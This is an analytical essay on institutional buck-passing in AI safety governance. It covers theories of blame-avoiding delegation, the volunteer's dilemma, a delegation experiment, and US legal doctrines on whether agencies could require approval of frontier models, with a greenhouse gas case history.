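# Institutional Buck-Passing and Who Decides AI Safety Questions

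## What institutional buck-passing is and why it happens

Institutional buck-passing occurs when a court, legislature, agency or company that has the power to decide a question refers it to another institution, with no assurance that the other will decide it. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have written about buck-passing for decades, mostly on subjects such as railroads, pollution or abortion. Institutions now also pass some questions about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to one another in this way.

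Faked campaign ads are one example. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, for a rule against deceptive AI-generated images and voices in political ads. In the summer of 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed that stations disclose AI-generated content in political ads. The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, objected that parts of the plan fell within the FEC's jurisdiction, but in August he said the FEC should wait for direction from Congress. In September the FEC declined to write a rule and said the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology a campaign uses. By the November election, the FCC had not finished its rule and Congress had passed no law on the subject.

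### Buck-passing, deference and default

Leaving a decision to another institution is proper when that institution has the power, the information and a duty to make it. This is *principled deference*. A city council defers in this way when it leaves the safety of a new drug to the national drug regulator, which can refuse approval, holds the trial data and must by law rule on the application. Without that legal duty, the council could only hope that the regulator would rule.

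A *decision by default* is the outcome that takes effect because no institution with power over the matter has acted. In the 2024 election, this meant campaigns operated under the old misrepresentation ban and whatever laws individual states had passed.

Whether a referral is deference or buck-passing depends on the receiver's position at the time, not on the sender's motives or a lucky decision later. Referrals to Congress, the most common kind, will rarely count as principled deference, however respectfully worded, because Congress can legislate on almost any AI question but is not obliged to. Such a referral may not be buck-passing either, because an institution can only pass on a power it holds, and legal doctrines of deference often determine whether it holds that power. There are also serious arguments that leaving a question open can be wise.

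Four questions sort out a given case:

1. Who had the power to decide?
2. Did they decide or refer?
3. Could and must the receiver act?
4. What happened meanwhile, and who chose it?

The campaign ads are a mixed case. The FEC's commissioners disagreed about how far the agency's power over AI fakes reached. The FEC decided only that existing law covers new tools and left the rest to Congress, which could act but had no duty to. Nobody in particular chose the state of the law on election day, though the FEC came closest, since it had considered a rule and rejected it.

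### Why politicians give decisions away

Fear of blame is the simplest explanation for buck-passing. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver developed this explanation in 1986, starting from what he called voters' negativity bias, the tendency to react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains of the same size. Politicians who help many people slightly and hurt a few badly can therefore lose more support than they gain. To avoid blame, they may pass the buck, keep an issue off the agenda, find a scapegoat or join whichever side becomes popular. Weaver's boldest prediction is that politicians will surrender discretion even when keeping it would let them claim credit. Politicians who mainly wanted credit or good policy would hold on to it. Politicians can also weigh credit and blame together, as in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of US asbestos policy from the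 1920s to the 1980s.

Four years before Weaver, Fiorina (1982), in *Legislative choice of regulatory forms*, asked why Congress sets up an agency to regulate when it could write a law for the courts to enforce. His 1981 draft collected possible reasons from earlier writers. Legislators may think agencies are superior, hold an ideology that favours delegation (giving an agency the power to make decisions), be unsure how regulation will work out, or want to escape the burdens of regulating directly, including the political ones. Later writers took up the last reason. The economists Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, quote Fiorina's claim that by giving an agency a general mandate, legislators "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" for the decisions that follow.

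Fiorina thought the usual defence, that modern problems are too complex and legislators too busy, was largely a rationalization, because politicians cope with complexity and find the time when they have an incentive. He also admitted that he had no definite answer to his own question and was setting out possible answers, most of them compatible with one another. His dismissal of complexity is a judgment, and he offered no test of it.

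Postell (2023) argues that it is only part of the explanation to say that Congress delegates because it lacks expertise and wants credit for vague goals while unelected officials take the blame. Congress is selective about what it delegates. It handed over the closing of military bases, where members protecting their own districts produce a bad result for everyone, but it holds back where it suspects that officials would pursue their own goals. Delegating base closures let members escape blame, but it also got the bases closed, so delegation alone is a poor sign of buck-passing.

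Politicians can pass decisions to courts as well as to agencies, the case Fiorina described. *The Nonmajoritarian Difficulty* (Graber 1993) argues that US justices have most often struck down laws when the governing coalition could not or would not settle a dispute, and that prominent politicians have deliberately invited them to do so. Graber was responding to legal scholars' long-standing worry that unelected judges overrule elected majorities. He argued that no such majority existed on many of the most divisive questions.

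Buck-passing arises when leaders face what Graber calls a crosscutting issue, one that splits their party internally. The Democrats of the New Deal era included southern defenders of racial segregation and northern intellectuals who detested it, so any firm position would have alienated part of the party. Leaders first straddle such an issue or change the subject. If the issue persists, they can declare it a matter for the states, give it to experts, or leave it to judges, who hold office for life and risk less by deciding. Late nineteenth-century leaders chose experts when they created the Interstate Commerce Commission and told it, in vague terms, to reform the railroads. When politicians leave an issue to judges, the invitation can be very faint, and sometimes they need only refrain from restraining a court that is already willing to decide.

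Graber's theory is more specific than Weaver's about when leaders will pass the buck. He expects them to give up disputes that split their own party and fight to keep those that set it against the other party. He adds that some officials hand a dispute to the courts because a court may deliver a policy they want but can't openly campaign for, not because they are timid.

Leaving enforcement to lawsuits, however, is different from leaving policy to judges. Courts are harder than agencies for legislators to supervise once a law has passed, and less equipped to make policy. *Legislating for Litigation* argues that these weaknesses give Congress reason to write more of the policy itself when it relies on litigation, and tests this argument on significant federal regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008. If the argument is right, Congress may decide more of the policy in a statute enforced through lawsuits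 than in one that creates an agency.

### Many hands and many regulators

In all of these explanations, a politician foresees trouble and avoids responsibility for it. But responsibility can also be lost when nobody is trying to avoid it. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political philosopher Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson thought that two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped to cause the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

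Much of Thompson's work challenges the excuses officials make. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" is often factually true in a large organisation, where one official can replace another. But Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that if this excuse clears one official, it clears all the others too, leaving no one who caused the outcome. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. "I had no choice" is also a weak excuse, because it usually means that the speaker did not choose the range of options. In Thompson's example, regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to insist on more spending on safety. Many institutions that plead lack of power can likewise be asked what they could have done with the power they had.

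Thompson concedes that this method cannot always account for the full harm. After an oil spill or a financial crisis, all the individual faults together can add up to far less than the damage. He proposes appointing specific people, independent and well informed, to oversee an organisation's structure and answer for its defects in future. He notes the irony that this creates more hands. He also shows that such bodies find it hard to blame individuals. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 declined to do so, and one of its co-chairs later said that a list of culprits would have blown the commission apart.

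The many hands Thompson describes mostly belong to people inside one organisation. William Buzbee, a law professor, described a similar problem among regulators in *The Regulatory Commons* (2003). In the familiar tragedy of the commons, herders who share a pasture overgraze it. Buzbee treats the opportunity to regulate as a commons that regulators may neglect instead of overuse. This risk arises when several regulators could each claim authority over a harm, none has primacy, and their jurisdictions do not match the harm's causes and effects.

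People who want action don't know which regulator to ask, so they spread their demands across several. Each regulator hears only a fraction of them and concludes that the need is modest. Regulators can also expect little credit for acting, because others can undercut the effort and may make it ineffective. They risk little blame if they do nothing, since nobody can say whose job it was. Buzbee expects long periods of inattention, with occasional bursts of regulation, sometimes strict, after an event convinces the public that there is a crisis.

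These accounts disagree about whether anyone decides the question. Fiorina's agency and Graber's court do decide it, and the public cannot vote out the people who made the decision. In Buzbee's regulatory commons, nobody decides it, and nobody has to pass it on because nobody was responsible for it to begin with. The accounts also differ on blame. Weaver's politicians pass the buck because they expect blame, while Buzbee's regulators do not act because they expect none. Rising public anger should therefore make the politicians more evasive and the regulators more active, a difference that could be observed, at least in principle. It also matters for reform. Giving one body a clear duty would fix a regulatory commons, but it would do little about legislators who benefit from vagueness, because they would have to write the duty themselves.

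The campaign ads resemble Buzbee's commons in that two agencies and Congress could all address the problem. They don't fit it fully, because Cooksey warned another agency off the subject, and an agency with no interest in it would have no reason to do that. Institutions sometimes protect a power they don't intend to use.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory shows how regulators can neglect a problem they all want solved. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Diekmann (1985) modelled a group in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone. He had in mind the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had found among bystanders at emergencies, where each witness leaves it to the others to help.

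Suppose any one of n regulators can fix a problem. The fix is worth b to each of them, and whoever acts loses c, which is less than b. They choose at the same time without consulting each other. A lone regulator will always act. If there are two or more, each would rather another did it, but would act if sure that nobody else would.

In the symmetric equilibrium, every regulator stays idle with the same probability q, which makes acting and waiting equally attractive. Acting yields b − c for certain, while waiting yields b unless all the other n − 1 regulators also stay idle, for an average of b(1 − q^(n−1)). Setting the two equal gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)), the formula that Diekmann (1993) restates from the earlier paper. The probability that all n stay idle and the problem goes untouched is q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

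| Regulators | Chance that a given one acts (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that nobody acts (c/b = 0.5) | Chance that nobody acts (c/b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Adding regulators makes neglect more likely, but the chance that nobody acts never rises above c/b. When c is small relative to b, someone usually acts even if there are many regulators. Less obviously, the equilibrium is wasteful. Each regulator's expected gain is b − c, the same as if it had done the job itself, so it gains nothing from the others being there. With b = 100, c = 50 and four regulators, their expected gains in equilibrium total 200. A rule that names one of them to act would give that one 50 and the other three 100 each, or 350 in all.

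Such a rule would select a different kind of equilibrium, in which one player acts and the rest rely on it. The game has n of these, and Diekmann remarks that players usually cannot reach them without coordination. A statute that gives one agency the duty to act provides that coordination, and it also separates principled deference from buck-passing.

The model leaves out a good deal, including differences in what it costs each regulator to act. If two regulators each value the fix at 100, but acting costs one of them 20 and the other 80, the mixed equilibrium has the low-cost regulator acting only 20% of the time and the high-cost regulator 80% of the time, because those are the rates that make each indifferent between acting and waiting. Few people would expect that of real agencies, and the equilibrium in which only the low-cost regulator acts looks more plausible.

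The model also leaves out credit and blame, but they are easy to add because they change the cost of acting. If the regulator who acts earns praise worth 30, its net cost falls from 50 to 20, and the chance that all four regulators stay idle drops from 0.40 to about 0.12. If acting instead brings blame worth 30, that chance rises to about 0.74. Without blame, adding more regulators could never raise it above 0.50.

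Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a version of the dilemma in which players can watch each other and must decide how long to wait for somebody else to move first. This is closer to agencies' situation, and the likely harm is delay rather than outright neglect. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, showed that inaction still becomes more likely in larger groups when several may volunteer but only one has to do the work. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), however, volunteers share the burden, which falls steeply as more come forward. If the burden is low enough to begin with, a larger group can then be more likely to act. This may apply to agencies that can pool staff and evidence.

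### An experiment on delegation and blame

Weaver and Fiorina both assume that handing over a decision moves the blame. Bartling and Fischbacher tested this with students at two Zurich universities. They put participants in groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs (about $2.40 at the time). Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the two receivers 1 point each. In the main version, A could also delegate the choice to B, who earned the same as A and then had to choose. A random draw then picked one receiver, who could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the other players. The experimenters treated these deductions as a measure of blame.

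Receivers put most of the blame on whoever chose the unfair split. When A chose it, they deducted an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose it, they deducted 1.31 from A and 3.96 from B. People in A's position saw the advantage of delegating, and 56% (20 of 36) did so when receivers could punish, compared with 17% (6 of 35) when receivers could not. Delegating also had the highest expected earnings, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly.

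Letting A delegate changed who was held responsible for the unfair split, but it did not make the receivers any poorer. With punishment available, 38% of groups ended with the unfair split when A had to choose alone, and 39% when A could delegate.

In another version, A could delegate only to a die with a known 40% chance of the unfair split. Receivers deducted 2.98 points from A after a bad roll, compared with 1.31 when B chose the unfair split and 4.64 when A chose it in person in the die version. In a version with ten rounds, receivers never learned to see through delegation. The share of people in A's position who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five as they learned to use it.

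To explain the pattern, Bartling and Fischbacher defined responsibility as a player's share in raising the probability of the bad outcome. Most observers expected A and B to choose much alike, so delegating barely raised that probability, and the average share was 0.02 for A and 0.98 for B. This measure alone accounted for 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure of how unequal the result was and 29% for a measure of how unkind each player's intention was. Under the same definition, an institution that delegates can bear more responsibility than A did in the experiment. If it refers a question to another body that is likely to do nothing, it raises the chance that nothing happens, so it keeps part of the responsibility.

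How far these results apply outside the laboratory is less clear. B could neither refuse the decision nor pass it on, so the experiment shows how blame shifts to someone who is certain to decide, which buck-passing doesn't guarantee. The receivers also saw exactly who had done what. The public seldom does, and if Thompson is right about many hands, that should make blame easier to shift outside the laboratory. Reputation should make it harder, because courts and agencies deal with the same people for decades, while the Zurich experimenters reshuffled their groups every round. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, notes that experiments have found blame shifting even to agents with no effective power, but objects that games about splitting money measure blame only indirectly.

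Evidence from politics points partly in the opposite direction. In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves found in experiments that executives who accept responsibility for a crisis do better with the public than those who deflect it, because citizens come to think more highly of them as leaders. Both findings can hold, because Miller and Reeves's executives already face a crisis, while Bartling and Fischbacher's delegators hand off the decision before anything has gone wrong. A governor or president is also one visible person, who can win respect by accepting responsibility. Each of the 535 voting members of Congress would gain little of that respect, so a legislature may still do better to delegate early.

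## The legal rules that let an institution decline to decide

In the United States, a legislature faces few legal obstacles to delegating early, and agencies and courts can lawfully decline to decide some questions. These rules answer two of the four questions in any case, namely who had the power to decide and whether the receiver had to act. Most of the rules come from the Supreme Court, which changed several of them between 2024 and 2026.

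### Congress and the intelligible principle

The Constitution places all federal legislative power in Congress, and the *nondelegation doctrine* bars Congress from giving that power away. Congress can still leave agencies wide discretion if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the latest failed challenge.

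The Supreme Court case *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress told the FCC to collect the money from telecommunications carriers but did not set an amount. For the first quarter of 2022, the FCC set the charge at 25.2% of carriers' projected revenue. Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had to set a cap or a rate itself.

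The justices disagreed, six to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter. Kagan found enough guidance here, because the FCC must raise a "sufficient" amount, enough to fund the subsidies and no more, and may subsidise only services that are essential, affordable and widely used. She thought a numerical cap would be a poor safeguard anyway, since a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would meet that requirement.

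The FCC relies on a private non-profit company to run the fund and project its costs. A lower court had objected that this arrangement hid whether Congress, the FCC or the company was responsible for the size of the charge. That objection was a constitutional version of Thompson's problem of many hands. The justices rejected it, holding that an agency may use a private body's recommendations if the agency keeps the final say. The FCC has 14 days to change each published figure, and if it does nothing, its rules treat the figure as its own decision, so it is still clearly responsible.

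The intelligible-principle test concerns only how much guidance Congress gives an agency, so a statute with a clear policy and firm boundaries can pass even if it sets no deadline and doesn't require the agency to decide anything. Congress can also decline to legislate, and no court can order it to pass a law.

### Agencies and the freedom not to act

An agency that can enforce a law may usually choose not to. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from using drugs for lethal injection, a use the agency had never approved. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress can overcome that presumption only by showing that it meant to limit the agency's discretion and providing meaningful standards for doing so.

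The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency’s Discretion* explains that judges can't find an abuse of discretion without a standard to measure it against. Some statutes are so broad that there is "no law to apply". So the more loosely Congress delegates, the harder it is to challenge the agency for doing nothing.

*Chaney* does not cover an agency's refusal to write a rule, which courts do review, though lightly. The justices also left open whether courts can review a refusal to enforce that rests only on the agency's belief that it lacks the power, which is a legal claim judges can check. An agency that cites other priorities is therefore safer in court than one that says it lacks authority, even if the second explanation is more informative.

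The remedy for inaction is also narrow. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the Bureau of Land Management keep off-road vehicles from damaging land that Congress had told it to preserve for possible designation as wilderness. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. Congress had set a goal and left the means to the bureau, so a judge had no specific step to order. Under this rule, a statutory duty to "promote safe AI" would be nearly impossible to enforce. It would be much easier to enforce a duty to rule on each application within 90 days, since people win suits over missed deadlines.

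### Courts and the cases they will not hear

Federal courts may decide only what the Constitution calls cases and controversies, which the Supreme Court described in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) as "concrete disputes with consequences for the parties involved". To enforce this limit, the rule of *standing* requires whoever sues to show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that the court could remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers sued because they feared that the government would intercept their calls. They lost because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending".

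Someone whom a chatbot has already harmed can sue, but someone who fears that a future AI model will help to build a weapon has a weaker claim to standing. Standing rules also favour companies in disputes over regulation. A company can nearly always challenge a rule that restricts it, but people often can't challenge the absence of a rule that would have protected them.

Under the *political question* doctrine, federal courts cannot decide a question, no matter who raises it, if the Constitution commits the matter to another branch or judges have no workable standard for deciding it. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), five of the nine justices held that federal courts cannot judge when a legislature has gone too far in drawing electoral districts to favour one party. They pointed out that the states and Congress could act, but Congress had no duty to do so, and some state legislators owed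 their seats to the maps in question. If the majority was right that the Constitution gave judges no power to decide the question, the Court was not passing the buck, although the result looks similar.

Deference on national security is different because judges usually take the case and then give great weight to the executive's view. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside review board could not second-guess the denial of a security clearance unless Congress had authorized it to. Such deference can leave a bad decision in place, but it is less likely to leave a question undecided, since the executive has normally made a decision before anybody sues.

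### From agencies to judges, and from judges to Congress

For forty years, the *Chevron* rule of 1984 required judges to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. *Loper Bright* ended that rule, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They can still learn from the agency's experience. If the best reading is that Congress gave the agency a choice, judges must respect that choice and check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. Congress can therefore still leave policy decisions to agencies, but ambiguity in a statute is no longer enough to do so.

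The more demanding *major questions doctrine* requires an agency that claims power over a matter of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court first used the name in a majority opinion in 2022, in a case about power plant emissions, and in 2023 relied on the doctrine to stop President Biden from cancelling $430 billion of student debt.

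The rules make it legally riskier for an agency to act than not to act. To apply an old statute to a new danger, an agency has to convince judges that its reading is the best one and, if the stakes are high enough, that Congress clearly intended it. If the agency fails, the choice returns to Congress, which can ignore it. An agency that leaves the danger alone faces neither test, and under *Chaney*, courts often won't review its inaction.

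In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court applied these ideas to a president. Donald Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on almost every trading partner under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" imports. The justices held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts refused to make an exception for emergencies, noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than forty years ago. But only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of his opinion that used the major questions doctrine. Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

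The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the major questions doctrine now looks weaker. Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided differently without it, and Barrett now describes her version as ordinary interpretation. Levin is persuasive about the reasoning, but the votes matter too. The three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs, but all had previously applied the doctrine to domestic regulation. An agency that claimed a sweeping new domestic power would still face six justices who have used the doctrine, or five if Barrett's milder version let the agency through.

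In June 2026 the Supreme Court also changed who answers for an agency's choices. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held, again by six to three, that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) finds that members of dozens of similar commissions have probably lost their protection from at-will dismissal too. On the same day, however, the Court upheld that protection for governors of the Federal Reserve.

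Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that having several people in charge of the executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". The ruling should make buck-passing harder in that respect, because a president can no longer plausibly blame an independent commission for failing to act.

However, it also makes power harder for Congress to take back. Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, described a ratchet effect. Congress can give an agency power by a simple majority, but a president who now controls that power has every reason to veto a bill taking it back, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. He suspected that Congress might never have delegated so much if it had known that presidents would control these commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the tools Congress still has include refusing to confirm nominees and requiring a quorum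 or a supermajority before a commission can act. These would mostly help Congress stop an agency from acting and would do little to make one decide.

### Could an agency require approval of a frontier model?

A federal official might want developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) bases such a system on aircraft certification and drug approval, because both require a company to show that its product is safe before selling it. No existing statute sets up a similar system for AI models in general, though several powers would allow part of it.

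| Power and holder | What it allows | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (Commerce Department) | Licences for sending software and technology abroad or sharing them with foreign nationals in the US | Sharing among Americans |
| IEEPA (president) | Blocking or licensing transactions during a declared emergency | Needs a largely foreign threat and property in which a foreigner has an interest |
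| Defense Production Act (president) | Demanding information from industry and putting defence contracts first | No general power to license products |
| FTC Act (FTC) | Suing over unfair or deceptive practices, or banning them by rule | No power to approve products before sale |
| Voluntary agreements (CAISI) | Testing models when developers agree | No regulatory power |

The Commerce Department has the strongest claim. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models. That May it announced that it would rescind the rule. An export licence can act as a licence for release, because a developer that can't separate its foreign users from its American ones may have to withdraw a model from everybody. Anthropic did this with two models after an export-control letter in June 2026. Congress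 also exempted these controls from the usual public comment and judicial review requirements, so a developer has fewer ways to contest a refusal.

Part of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. The order required developers training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results, but they did not need permission to release a model. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Act also lets a president direct how companies allocate materials and services for national defence. But he may not use that power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds it scarce and essential to defence, so the Act would be a poor fit for licensing commercial AI models.

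The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The agency could try to write a rule making it unfair to release a powerful model without testing it, but courts might well resist. In 2024 a federal judge in Texas set aside the FTC's near-total ban on agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, ruling that the agency lacked the authority. The FTC is also short of commissioners, with only two of its five seats filled when the justices ruled in June 2026.

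CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and has much of the technical expertise that the FTC lacks. But it can't require a developer to submit a model, or block a release if the tests go badly. Some regulators can require approval within their own fields, as the FDA can for AI that a company sells as a medical device. A general-purpose model doesn't become a medical device just because people ask it about their symptoms.

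None of these bodies has both the power to approve frontier models in general and a duty to rule on them, so leaving the question to them would not be principled deference by Congress.

### Must Congress act first?

Mark and Scher argue that Congress must pass a new law before any agency can run an approval system, partly because of the major questions doctrine. The tariff case supports their argument. Roberts observed that when Congress lets a president set tariffs, it does so explicitly and with limits, and that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in nearly fifty years. Congress has also been explicit when it wanted products approved before sale, as with drugs and aircraft. A judge could infer that Congress would have been just as explicit if it had wanted this for AI.

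The best reply is that Congress has been explicit about exports. IEEPA names both licences and exports, and the export control statute exists to authorize licensing. In the 1990s the government used such powers to require a licence to export encryption programs. Roberts's argument also relied on the fact that only Congress may impose tariffs in peacetime, and he did not decide how the major questions doctrine applies to other foreign affairs powers. Three dissenters were ready to exempt foreign affairs from it and three other justices did not rely on it, so there may be no majority for using it against an export licence.

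This reply is good enough to defend an order stopping a particular model from going abroad, but it is a much weaker defense of a general system of safety approval. Export law is about foreign access and national security, and the more openly officials used it to decide what Americans may use, the more they would seem to be using it beyond its purpose.

Free speech protection is another obstacle. When the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged the encryption licences, a federal district court agreed that his software was protected speech, and the litigation ended without a Supreme Court ruling. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that the Court's recent rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models, whose weights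 anyone can download.

Mark and Scher are therefore probably right about a general approval system, but the executive can already delay or block some individual releases. Even a new statute might not be enough. They warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI, so Congress would have to set a deadline for the agency's decisions as well as define what it may forbid.

### Is this just the separation of powers?

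Many lawyers would object to calling any of this buck-passing, because a judge who turns away a case beyond the court's power, or an agency that keeps within its statute, is obeying the Constitution. In his opinion in the tariff case, Gorsuch conceded that legislating can be hard and slow, but said it was designed to be. He argued that deliberation tempers impulse, and that laws that need broad support tend to last, so people can plan their lives around them. On this view, if Congress has not restricted the release of AI models, developers are free to release them, and that outcome is as legitimate as a statute.

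The objection succeeds where an institution lacks the power to decide, but it is weaker where the law only permits inaction. Under *Chaney*, an agency may ignore a danger it could address, but it doesn't have to, so an official who waits has chosen to wait.

Judges can also return too many questions to Congress. Barrett made this point against Gorsuch, whom she understood to require Congress to be precise about any major power it grants. If the Constitution allows Congress to grant a power, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" A judge who rejects the best reading of a statute on the ground that Congress should decide may be returning a question Congress has already answered.

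Institutions can all apply these doctrines correctly and still leave a question undecided. Consider a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Nobody has been hurt yet, so nobody has standing to sue the developer in federal court. An agency that interprets an old statute to cover the danger has to defend that interpretation before sceptical judges, but if it does nothing, it will probably never have to defend itself in court. Congress could settle the matter but has no duty to, and a president who prefers the existing arrangement can veto a bill. That leaves the developer to decide when to release the model. If Congress had required an agency to rule on the release by a fixed date, a court could at least order the agency to rule.

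## Greenhouse gas limits in the United States, 2007 to 2026

In 1999, nineteen organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit greenhouse gases from new motor vehicles. Over the next 27 years, EPA, Congress and the federal courts each left part of that decision to one of the others, often for reasons that look defensible on their own. In 2026, EPA returned to roughly its 2003 position, that the decision belongs to Congress.

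### EPA's refusal and *Massachusetts v. EPA*

The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit an air pollutant from new vehicles if the agency's administrator judges that it contributes to pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Lawyers call that judgment an *endangerment finding*. The Act sets no deadline for making one.

EPA denied the petition in August 2003. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) recounts that EPA's general counsel had concluded that the Act did not authorize it to regulate gases for their effect on the climate. An earlier general counsel had concluded in 1998 that carbon dioxide did fall within EPA's authority. EPA reasoned that if Congress had wanted it to address an issue as important as climate change, Congress would have said so clearly, an early use of the idea behind the major questions doctrine. EPA added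 that it would not regulate even if it could, because limits on cars would be a "piecemeal approach" that conflicted with the president's plans.

Massachusetts, eleven other states and several of the petitioners sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected both of EPA's reasons by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens found that greenhouse gases easily fit the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. He called EPA's policy reasons "divorced from the statutory text", because under the Act the decision depends only on whether a pollutant endangers people. EPA could refuse to regulate if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation for being unable or unwilling to decide.

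Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote dissents that would have left EPA's decision in place. Roberts thought that Massachusetts had no standing and that complaints of this kind were for Congress and the president to resolve. Scalia argued that the majority had no basis in text or precedent for rejecting EPA's reasons for putting off a judgment.

The justices set no deadline, and the Bush administration delayed. In December 2007 EPA emailed the White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases were a danger, but officials there declined to open the message, the *New York Times* later reported. In July 2008 EPA's administrator, Stephen Johnson, published a long request for comments, in which he called the Act "ill-suited" to regulating greenhouse gases. President Obama's EPA made the finding in December 2009. It calculated that US vehicles produced about 23% of the country's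 greenhouse gases and 4% of the world's. EPA set the first limits on cars in 2010.

### The climate bill of 2009 and 2010

Meanwhile Congress came close to deciding for itself. In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, 219 to 212. It would have capped emissions, with a target of 17% below 2005 levels by 2020, and let companies trade permits. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, many from districts that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. The issue was crosscutting in Graber's sense because it split the party that controlled both chambers.

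The Senate never voted on a companion bill. Its Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010, conceding that he lacked the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Six weeks earlier, the Senate had rejected, 47 to 53, a resolution by Senator Lisa Murkowski to cancel the endangerment finding. She argued that elected members of Congress should make climate policy instead of EPA officials. The Senate therefore left the decision with EPA and did not set climate policy itself.

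### How *American Electric Power* closed the federal courts

Eight states, New York City and three land trusts had taken a different approach in 2004, suing five power companies that together emitted about a tenth of the carbon dioxide from human activity in the United States. They asked a judge to cap those emissions and lower the cap each year, arguing that the emissions were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. The case relied on *federal common law*, the rules that federal judges have long made themselves in a few areas, such as pollution that crosses state lines.

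The trial judge dismissed the suit as a political question because it called for an "initial policy determination" by the elected branches. An appeals court reinstated the suit, and it reached the Supreme Court in 2011 as *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*.

The justices ruled 8–0 against the states. Congress can displace federal common law by passing a statute that addresses the same issue. The states argued that the Clean Air Act had not yet done so, because EPA had set no limits for existing power plants, and that judges should fill the gap until it did. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg rejected this argument because Congress had given EPA the choice of whether and how to regulate power plants, and "the delegation is what displaces federal common law". Judges would have no grounds to step in even if EPA finished its work and chose to set no limits at all. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal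 blog, explained that day that displacement depends on what Congress did, not on how quickly EPA acts.

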